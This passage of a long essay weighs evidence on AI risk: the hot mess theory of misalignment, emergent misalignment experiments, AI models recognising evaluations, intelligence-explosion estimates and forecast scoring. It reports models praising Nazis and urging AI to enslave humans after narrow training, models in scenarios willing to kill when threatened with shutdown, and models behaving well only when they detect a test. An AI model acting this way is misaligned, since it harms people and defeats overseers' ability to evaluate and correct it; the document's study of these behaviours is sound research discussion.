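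The first evidence for the theory in Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* was a survey. Some people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. But Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, points out that Sohl-Dickstein sent the survey to friends. The survey also measured impressions, and a simple animal may seem coherent merely because we see it do few things. In the online discussion of the essay, a reader objected that the argument seems to imply that stronger agents can't harm weaker ones, even though humans, who are incoherent by this account, have exterminated many species.

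Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced impressions with measurements. They divided a model's errors into two parts. Bathroom scales that always read two kilograms too high have a bias, while scales that give a different reading each time have variance. In the same way, an AI can make the same mistake every time or a new one at each attempt:

error = bias² + variance

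incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means the model's mistakes are all consistent, and a score of 1 means they are all random. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would score close to 0.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them). Each model usually attempted every task at least 30 times. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about what the model would do in situations relevant to safety, such as being disconnected.

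The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors became. Hard questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question to check whether difficulty explained this. The long attempts were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

Model size had a less consistent effect. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, but that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the models larger reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

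These experiments tested two general claims, and the results count against both. The synthetic experiment does not fit the claim that smarter systems are always more coherent, and the results on easy questions do not fit the claim that they are always less coherent. Hägele and colleagues still predict that advanced AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

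That prediction assumes, among other things, that incoherence is a good guide to danger, but incoherence measures only the share of the error that is random. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which is almost perfectly incoherent by this measure but almost never wrong. A rock, by contrast, is perfectly coherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models could explain the same results.

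Every task with a bias score had a clear right answer, so the experiments could not show what happens when developers train an AI towards the wrong target. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this. They worry that if the target is badly specified, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve, because the random error would shrink while the fault in the target remained. They also assume that the models are not deliberately hiding anything.

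It also matters how hard a superintelligence would find it to take over the world. The results for difficult questions suggest that the attempt would go wrong in random ways if the task were hard, but the results for easy questions suggest the opposite if it were easy.

Random errors can also be corrected. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. Suppose bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, so that incoherence is 75 per cent. Averaging ten answers would cut the variance to 0.03 and incoherence to about 23 per cent. Hägele and colleagues note that an AI acting in the world often cannot undo a step and try again. It could still compare ten plans before acting.

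### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws, which it learned to supply without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. For example, it praised Nazis and recommended that AIs enslave humans. In a comparison experiment, the code was equally flawed but the user had requested it for a computer security class. The broad change did not appear, so the effect depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

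Later experiments have found the same effect with other training material. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models with narrow training in medicine, finance or sport. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its subject, eight times each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the financial model 34.5 per cent and the sports model 27.3 per cent.

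The effect is broad, but Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model becomes much worse on some questions than on others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity on the same questions before the narrow training. They also varied the training schedule to try to teach the narrow task without the wider damage, but found no strong example of success.

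GPT-4o praised Nazis after being trained on careless code, which contradicts the claim that narrow training has narrow effects. Nobody had trained it to do this, so the result is a problem for Barnett and colleagues' claim that "you do get what you train for". It is also a problem for the alien-drives theory, because the model has apparently learned that different kinds of wickedness belong together, which is a very human idea. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives a reason to expect this. Training begins with a vast amount of human writing, so a model has to learn early on what people mean by words like "harmlessness" and "honesty".

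In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept the result as good news, "albeit a minor one". If bad behaviours tend to occur together, good ones may too, so training an AI to be good in one way could make it better in others. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore let experiments change their minds, contrary to what the word "unfalsifiable" suggests, though they do not say by how much.

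They argue that the result matters little for superintelligence, for two reasons. First, the model's idea of goodness may only resemble actual goodness. Llama 2, an older model, refused to explain how to gut a fish because it considered this unethical, and a superintelligence that took such an idea to extremes could do great harm. Second, an AI that has a concept of goodness need not act on it. For example, ChatGPT can explain that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions and then encourage those delusions itself.

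An optimist who applies the experiment to superintelligence has to assume that the parts of the package stay linked as AI becomes more capable, and that the package controls what the AI does. A pessimist who cites the same experiment to show how easily training can corrupt an AI also has to assume that the parts stay linked. Researchers can partly test this shared assumption by repeating the experiment on each new generation of models and checking whether the links get stronger or weaker.

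### What ape language research got wrong

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, risks repeating the mistakes of researchers who tried to teach sign language to apes in the 1970s. They say that those researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for. Some had reported remarkable conversations with apes, but the psychologist Herbert Terrace then studied video recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied what his teachers had just signed.

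The dispute about the six cases contains all three faults. Yudkowsky and Soares write that nine of ten models showed a willingness to kill, but they add that the models may only have "acted out" this willingness. That qualification is important, since a language model that continues a story about an AI under threat may produce a murder because such stories often contain one. To test this, researchers would have to vary the story, for example by removing the threat to the model but keeping the chance to kill. If the model killed as often without the threat, self-preservation would be a poor explanation.

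Betley and colleagues' experiment is more informative because it included this kind of comparison. Training on the same flawed code did not produce the effect when the code had a harmless purpose, so training on flawed code alone does not explain it.

The criticism applies equally to reassuring evidence. Barnett and colleagues mention the millions of people who use AI every day without catching it scheming. This evidence is also anecdotal, because nobody designed those conversations to reveal scheming and most of them gave the AI no opportunity for it. The criticism also doesn't show that scheming is absent. Terrace's recordings were a reason to doubt that Nim could form sentences, but not a reason to stop studying what apes can do.

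### When an AI recognises a test

Unlike the chimpanzees in language experiments, AI models can increasingly detect that they are being tested. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios that models have started to cheat more and to recognise when they are under evaluation (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Testers then have to work out how such a model would behave outside a test. *Nobody knows how to reliably test for AI safety* compares this to a child who behaves well at home under a parent's eye and then leaves for college.

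A simple model shows how quickly this can make good results worthless. Suppose that a safe AI always passes a certain test. An unsafe AI recognises the test with probability *q* and then behaves well. Otherwise it misbehaves 90 per cent of the time. The chance that the unsafe AI passes is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.1

Suppose a safe AI always passes a test, while an unsafe AI always passes when it recognises the test and passes 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If the unsafe AI never recognises the test, a safe AI is 10 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. If the unsafe AI recognises the test 80 per cent of the time, its chance of passing rises to 82 per cent, and a safe AI is only about 1.2 times as likely to pass. Running the same test a thousand times would not help much if the AI recognised it every time.

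People can already study the mock dictator's problem in existing AI systems. Bob behaves well because he knows that his power isn't real, and an AI may behave well because it detects a test, long before it could take over anything. Testers can give a model the same task with and without signs of a test, such as an invented company name, and compare the results. A difference would show that the signs matter. If there is no difference, being tested may not affect the model's behavior, or the model may have detected another sign that the testers left in.

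Bad results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave badly to match what the scenario seems to call for. Larger and more varied experiments could resolve some of these doubts, but Axios reports that outside researchers often share a single limited connection to a new model and cannot run large evaluations before its release.

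## Evidence from measurements of AI's effect on its own progress

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) restates the claim that AI will rapidly improve itself as a claim about one number, *r*, which people can estimate from the history of AI research before any AI system does that research alone. The paper gives a good deal of technical detail, and it appeared eighteen months before Newport complained that people invoke recursive self-improvement without any.

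The number *r* is how many times AI software doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. "Software" means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data. Software doubles when the same chips can do twice as much intellectual work, either because twice as many copies of an AI fit on them or because each copy has become that much better at research.

### Two ways the rounds could go

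Eth and Davidson illustrate the idea with a toy model in which AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. At first the chips can run one AI, which writes one research paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. Each later doubling needs more papers than the last, because the AIs find the easiest improvements first. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how many more papers each doubling needs. The table continues their example to a fourth round.

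| Round | AIs at work | Papers, if each round needs 3 times as many | Months | Papers, if each round needs 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

When the work triples each round but the workforce only doubles, each round takes 50% longer than the last, and progress slows. When the work grows by only half and the workforce still doubles, each round takes three-quarters as long as the last. However many rounds there are, they then take no more than eight months in total. The toy model therefore has infinitely many AIs after eight months, so something would have to stop the growth before then.

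If each doubling of software needs *f* times as much research as the last, then

*r* = ln 2 / ln *f*

This gives about 0.6 for the fading case and 1.7 for the accelerating one. At *f* = 2, *r* is exactly 1 and every round takes the same amount of time.

Software could still improve quickly if *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling takes a month once AI has taken over the research. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes 32 times as good in about ten months. If *r* is 1.4, those four doublings take roughly 25, 20, 17 and 14 days. In both cases progress would at first be much faster than today's, which Forethought estimates at one doubling about every six months. A sudden speed-up would therefore not show that *r* is above 1. To find that out, someone would have to measure whether doubling times kept getting shorter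 after the company had automated all of its research and stopped adding chips.

### Estimates from human research

*r* can already be estimated, because it also describes research by people. If a field's software doubled 14 times while its total research effort doubled 10 times, *r* was 1.4. The research group Epoch's central estimate for image-recognition programs is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if AI automates all the research, but that nobody can be confident either way.

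Häggström had this work and the 2026 paper by Alan Chan of GovAI and 21 co-authors in mind when he wrote that calling the subject "purely speculative" would be a "terrible injustice" to the evidence. The two works are not independent, since Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors. Chan's co-authors also include people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The GovAI paper relies on newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The uncertainty is large, as two of the three 90 per cent intervals extend below 1, one to 0.38.

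To work out how quickly progress would accelerate, Chan and his co-authors write *r* as λ/β. These are the same two numbers as in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, the returns to research labour (λ) and the rate at which new ideas become harder to find (β). Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes

2^(β − λ) = 2^(−0.39) ≈ 0.76

times as long as the one before. They start from today's pace, at which software improvements double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as now. A year of today's progress would take about five weeks. That would be an extraordinary change, though much slower than Tegmark's takeoff within days.

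λ looks too high. It implies that twice as many researchers make discoveries 2.6 times as fast, even though, according to the same paper, additional researchers often duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, a tenfold speed-up would take almost two years instead of 17 months. The direction of the result depends only on *r*, but the speed depends on both parts of *r*, which are harder to estimate separately than *r* itself.

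The estimates of *r* could also be wrong in either direction. Research effort and computing power grew together in the past, so some of the improvement credited to better software may have come from more computing power, which would make *r* too high. Most estimates leave out improvements to a model after its main training, which would make *r* too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field. A narrow definition of the field misses contributions from neighbouring fields, while a broad one includes irrelevant work.

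These are ordinary disputes about data. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion now has to defend a value above 1, and a critic can challenge that value by counting researchers differently.

### Whether AI already drives its own progress

The number *r* describes what would happen after AI takes over all of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI's contribution is already large enough for progress to accelerate without any more people or chips. Their condition is

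return to research × gain in research from more capable AI × gain in capability from better software > 1

The return to research, which is similar to *r*, is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is assumed to be 1. Doubling software efficiency is estimated to add about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. With a return of 1, each additional point would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

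They compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still in doubt. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 per cent a point. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but also that the gain from each point is rising.

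The conclusion that AI has not reached the threshold depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and Anthropic is already past it. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power that goes to AI programmers grew 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues call their uncertainty "vast", and they found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI researchers.

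### What the companies reported in late 2026

In October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

To estimate *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort, we need to know how fast effort grew as well as how steadily software improved. Suppose that software doubles twice a year. If effort doubles 1.5 times a year, *r* is about 1.3. If help from AI has raised that to three times a year, with no change in software progress, *r* is about 0.7. Steady progress is therefore consistent with a high *r* if AI has added little to the company's research, and with a low *r* if AI has added a lot. It is evidence against the view that AI has already multiplied research effort and that *r* is well above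 1, because progress should then have become faster.

AI may have contributed less than its share of the code suggests. Decrypt also reported that about 88 per cent of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which AI agents greatly increased how much code developers wrote, but not how much software the firms released. The share of code that AI writes is the wrong measure to use as evidence of an intelligence explosion.

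A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This seems to contradict the October report, but the article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could be a major help in that sense and still only keep progress from slowing. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term because some people apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include nearly all technology. Kavukcuoglu's statement is compatible with any value of *r* above zero, since AI also contributes to every round of the fading case.

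In December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capability (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

The correction matters because outsiders generally estimate algorithmic progress by subtracting the effect of computing power from total progress. If they think a model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations when it took 10²⁶, they underestimate the efficiency of its software by a factor of three. If such errors have grown over time, software has improved faster than published estimates, and *r* is higher. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If companies achieved this progress by running far more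 experiments, research effort grew quickly too, and *r* could still be below 1.

| Observation | Fits *r* above 1 if | Fits *r* below 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at Google DeepMind stayed steady | AI has added little to research effort | AI has added a lot, but ideas have become much harder to find |
| Kavukcuoglu credits self-improvement | The gains would keep growing without more chips | The gains depend on more chips and on handing more tasks to AI |
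| Kaplan credits better algorithms | Software improved faster than research effort grew | Research effort, including experiments, grew faster still |

Outsiders can't fill in the missing figures. METR had unusually good access when preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying some of it could help rival developers. Even with that evidence, researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. So at present, most people have to rely on a summary from the few who can test claims about AI's effect on its own progress.

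Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee that work and how the company divides its computing power. The figures on computing power could supply the spending data that Cunningham and colleagues could not find.

### Beyond the measured range

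An estimate of *r* from past research applies to the future only if the relationship stays the same. The equations economists use for research have been reliable when inputs grew by a few per cent a year, but after full automation the number of researchers could grow far more than that. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and an AI uses roughly 5 × 10⁵ of them for a day of AI research. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, if an expert AI needs no more computing power to run than today's systems do. The equations have never been tested on a field with that many researchers.

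AI will probably speed up some parts of the work and leave others alone. If training a model consists of two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5. Overall efficiency nearly doubles, but further improvements to the same step would achieve almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". A measurement taken during one could show self-sustaining acceleration that was about to end. The physical limits on computers will eventually push *r* below 1 in any case.

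Experiments may become a bottleneck sooner. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and by one estimate OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its 2024 research computing power for such experiments and only 10 per cent for the final training of its models. The GovAI paper accepts that software alone probably could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. Nobody knows whether they do, but small experiments already predict some results at large scale, and better methods might extend those predictions.

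Time is another constraint, since training a leading model can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each improvement to shorten training. If software became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could train a model with ten times the effective computing power in a third of the time.

Some algorithms also bring large gains only in very large models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If the number of chips stopped growing, companies could not move to the larger runs where such designs are most useful, and progress would be slower than past data suggest. Davidson thinks the effect is small because he guesses that companies measure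 their progress over a few months, during which the size of their training runs hardly changes. He asks companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

### Speed and ability

Even if we knew *r* exactly, we would not know what the resulting system could do. If software improves 32-fold, a company might be able to run 32 times as many copies of the same AI researcher, or a smaller number of much better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it produces with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it has taken over. The distinction matters because, according to the GovAI paper, a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

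The curve Kaplan published has the same weakness as scaling laws, since it shows only how well Anthropic's models predict text. It also covers only the first stage of training, before the models learn to solve scientific problems and write code in a second stage.

An acceleration might also be confined to a few kinds of work. AI can improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making an algorithm faster or proving a theorem, and it needs those abilities for much of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues show that improvement at these tasks alone could keep the acceleration going while AI improved much more slowly at everything else. A company's research might then advance ten times as fast as before, while its AI was still no better than a person at negotiating a treaty or persuading a guard to let it through.

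## Evidence from dated forecasts and expert judgement

People can forecast when a superintelligence will arrive, and how likely that is, even though nobody can measure one yet. In 1965, I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultra-intelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that lists failed and still open forecasts. The date made his claim checkable, and the century ended without such a machine. But his wording doesn't show how badly he did, because "more probable than not" could mean 51 per cent or 95 per cent.

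### Scoring a forecast

If Good had given a number, people could have scored his forecast. The most common method is the Brier score:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. If Good meant 60 per cent, he would have scored 0.36, and if he meant 95 per cent, 0.90. Someone who answers "50 per cent" to every question always scores 0.25.

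The Brier score also discourages exaggeration. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but announces *p*, the score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes 70 per cent and says so can expect 0.21. If they announce 95 per cent to sound decisive, they can expect about 0.27.

A simpler method is to name an event, a threshold and a deadline, then grade the result. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has done this since 2018. Of the 69 forecasts it has graded, 33 were hits, 13 partly right and 23 misses. The misses were mostly about timing. In 2018, for example, it predicted that within a year access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. This was a miss in 2019, but without the deadline it would now look like a success,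 because by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

The report's writers grade themselves, which is a reason to be wary of the partial marks. But they publish a justification for each verdict so readers can dispute it.

### Claims from 2017, nine years later

The dispute over *Life 3.0* produced several statements that people can now check, though hardly any of them had a date.

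| Claim | What had happened by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks: no program understands a page of code as well as a student one month into a first class | AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code | True in 2017, no longer true |
| Walsh: it would take significant human effort to get AlphaGo to play even chess well | AlphaZero taught itself chess within a year | Failed |
| Walsh and Mitchell, in Dubhashi's summary: superintelligence is several decades away, if not more | Nobody has built one | Open until the 2040s at least |
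| Tegmark: Life 3.0 may arrive this century, perhaps in our lifetimes | Nobody has built it | Open, and almost impossible to refute |

Brooks used a description of the programs of 2017 to support his forecast that such programs were "a long way" from being better than people at writing AI systems. Later events can't make that description of 2017 false, but it no longer fits current programs, so it can't support the forecast any more. The forecast is still open, partly because Brooks did not say how many years he meant and partly because people still steer most of the code changes at Google DeepMind.

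Walsh's conjecture was about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaZero, which used the same principles, played chess against itself for four hours and then beat Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, by 28 wins to none in 100 games. Nobody had to teach AlphaZero any chess beyond the rules, so Walsh would have a weak defence if he replied that its designers had worked hard to make AlphaGo more general. He could still make that reply, because he never said how much effort was "significant".

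Dubhashi praised Walsh for being realistic and criticised Tegmark for speculating. Walsh's claim could be tested because it was a definite statement about a particular program, and it turned out to be wrong. Tegmark's claim has survived for nine years, but it was so heavily hedged that its survival does not count in its favour.

The claim that superintelligence is several decades away is easier to refute than Tegmark's. Superintelligence could arrive and refute it any day before the 2040s, but nobody can confirm it until then. Brooks privately told Tegmark he was 100 per cent sure "it" would not happen in Tegmark's lifetime. That forecast could also be refuted at any time, but not confirmed until Tegmark's lifetime ends. If Brooks is wrong, his Brier score will be 1, the worst possible.

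### Brooks's dated predictions

To counter careless talk about the future, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight on 1 January 2018, less than four months after his essay on the seven deadly sins. The dates went as late as 2050, and he promised to review the predictions every January for 32 years. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, he called this "self certifying the seriousness of my predictions".

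He labelled his predictions "no earlier than" a certain year, "by" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime", which meant not before 2050. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he judged that the predictions had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic.

In July 2026, Brooks separated his yearly updates from his old prediction tables because few dated events were left and many technologies had gone in directions nobody expected (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026). He will keep writing about the same three fields every January, but will mention an old prediction only when its date comes up. He will also follow five new ten-year predictions, one of them about large language models.

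Before retiring the tables, Brooks scored seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 before they were due. That left 19 open, including five dated "not in my lifetime". One of the seven was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. Brooks is probably right, but his score is itself a forecast because he gave it before the deadline.

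He was strict with himself in that case. In 2018 he had meant cars with no human help, but he now also counts services like Waymo's, whose staff can send the cars commands remotely, and this makes his prediction easier to refute. But 18 months earlier he had introduced a category called "hemming and hawing", for achievements that resemble what he said would take longer but differ from what people had promised. The category may describe such cases accurately, but it also lets a forecaster claim to be right when a reader might think he was wrong.

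Most of Brooks's successes are "no earlier than" predictions. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes early, so it succeeds even if the event never comes. He predicted no permanent human colony on Mars before 2036, and although he now thinks that date was "wildly optimistic", he will still be able to mark the prediction as correct. His predictions were still risky in 2018, because many people then expected driverless taxis and electric cars to spread much faster. He was too optimistic about space tourism. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in that business have paused their flights.

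Brooks's record is good on machines that have to work in streets, homes and launch sites, but it is a poorer guide to language models. According to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots* (2023), he wrote in January 2023 that these models "may find a niche" and that their novelty would wear off. He gave no date or threshold, but "niche" is hard to reconcile with a tool that millions of software developers use every day.

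Brooks's list has no entry for superintelligence. The closest is a robot with "any real idea" of its own existence, or of other people's, comparable to a six-year-old's understanding. He does not expect one before 2050. The date is clear, but the event is too vague to test reliably, because two people watching the same robot could disagree about whether its idea was real. He also made a vague prediction that AI's "next big thing" beyond deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Brooks counts language models as a success here, although they are a product of deep learning.

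### Sixty years of predicted arrivals

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala compared each date with the year of the prediction.

More than a third of the predictions gave dates 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts gave much the same answers as non-experts and disagreed widely with each other. Predictions whose dates had already passed looked just like those still open, so nothing in the open ones suggested they were any better.

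The best-known failed forecasts fit the pattern. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010, 22 years later.

These failures are good evidence that the forecasters had no reliable method, but weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. If people predict in every decade that it will arrive within twenty years, nearly all of those predictions will be wrong, but the ones made in the twenty years before it arrives will be right, perhaps by luck. The archive is also a poor source for a success rate because it lists failed and open predictions but none that came true.

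### Eighteen months of underestimates

Recent forecasts have mostly erred in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd writes about AI and had argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. The forecasts included his own, some from a panel he joined in August 2025, and some by superforecasters, people with the best records at forecasting world events.

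| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
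| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on economic output or employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that when these company heads said something would happen in six months, it usually took 6 to 18 months.

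In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation of the result could take several years. The median alone doesn't show how wrong the researchers were, because someone who gave an even chance by 2054 may also have given some chance to 2026. Todd's own forecast is easier to score because he gave a probability, 7 per cent, that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. If the solution holds up, his Brier score will be (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86.

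Todd's headline is a little too broad, because forecasts made one year ahead did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 per cent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7. For simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. The only large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where forecasters were 20 points too low. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated 2025 scores on nearly every benchmark. But she underestimated AI companies' yearly revenue, which reached $30.5 billion instead of the $17 billion she had expected.

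The many underestimates are also less independent than they look. Todd explains that AI had started to improve faster in 2024 and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters did the same, one wrong guess about the trend caused misses on several tests. The misses are good evidence that the faster trend continued, but they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five independent ones.

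*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes a survey, conducted in April and May 2026, of the panel that Todd had joined. Both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier. Their revision was reasonable, but FrontierMath measures performance on tasks with checkable answers, and revenue measures demand for products. Neither measures how close AI is to outperforming people at nearly everything.

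### A scenario that can fail early

*AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, connects such short-term measures to superintelligence. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it automates its programming and then develops superintelligence during 2027. Like Tegmark's Omega story, it describes a takeoff in detail, but it also predicts revenues, test scores and computing power from the first months onwards, so readers could start checking its predictions before the takeoff.

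The AI Futures Project graded its 2025 predictions in February 2026. The main figure in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the "pace of progress", which is 1 if events keep up with the scenario and 0.5 if they take twice as long. The overall pace was about 0.65, so ten months of the scenario took roughly 15 months in reality. The table includes a later figure from Todd.

| | *AI 2027* | Reality |
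|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals in late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months over the nearest American rival |
| Largest AI company's yearly revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

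With a lead that small, only a very short takeoff could produce the single winner that Tegmark describes.

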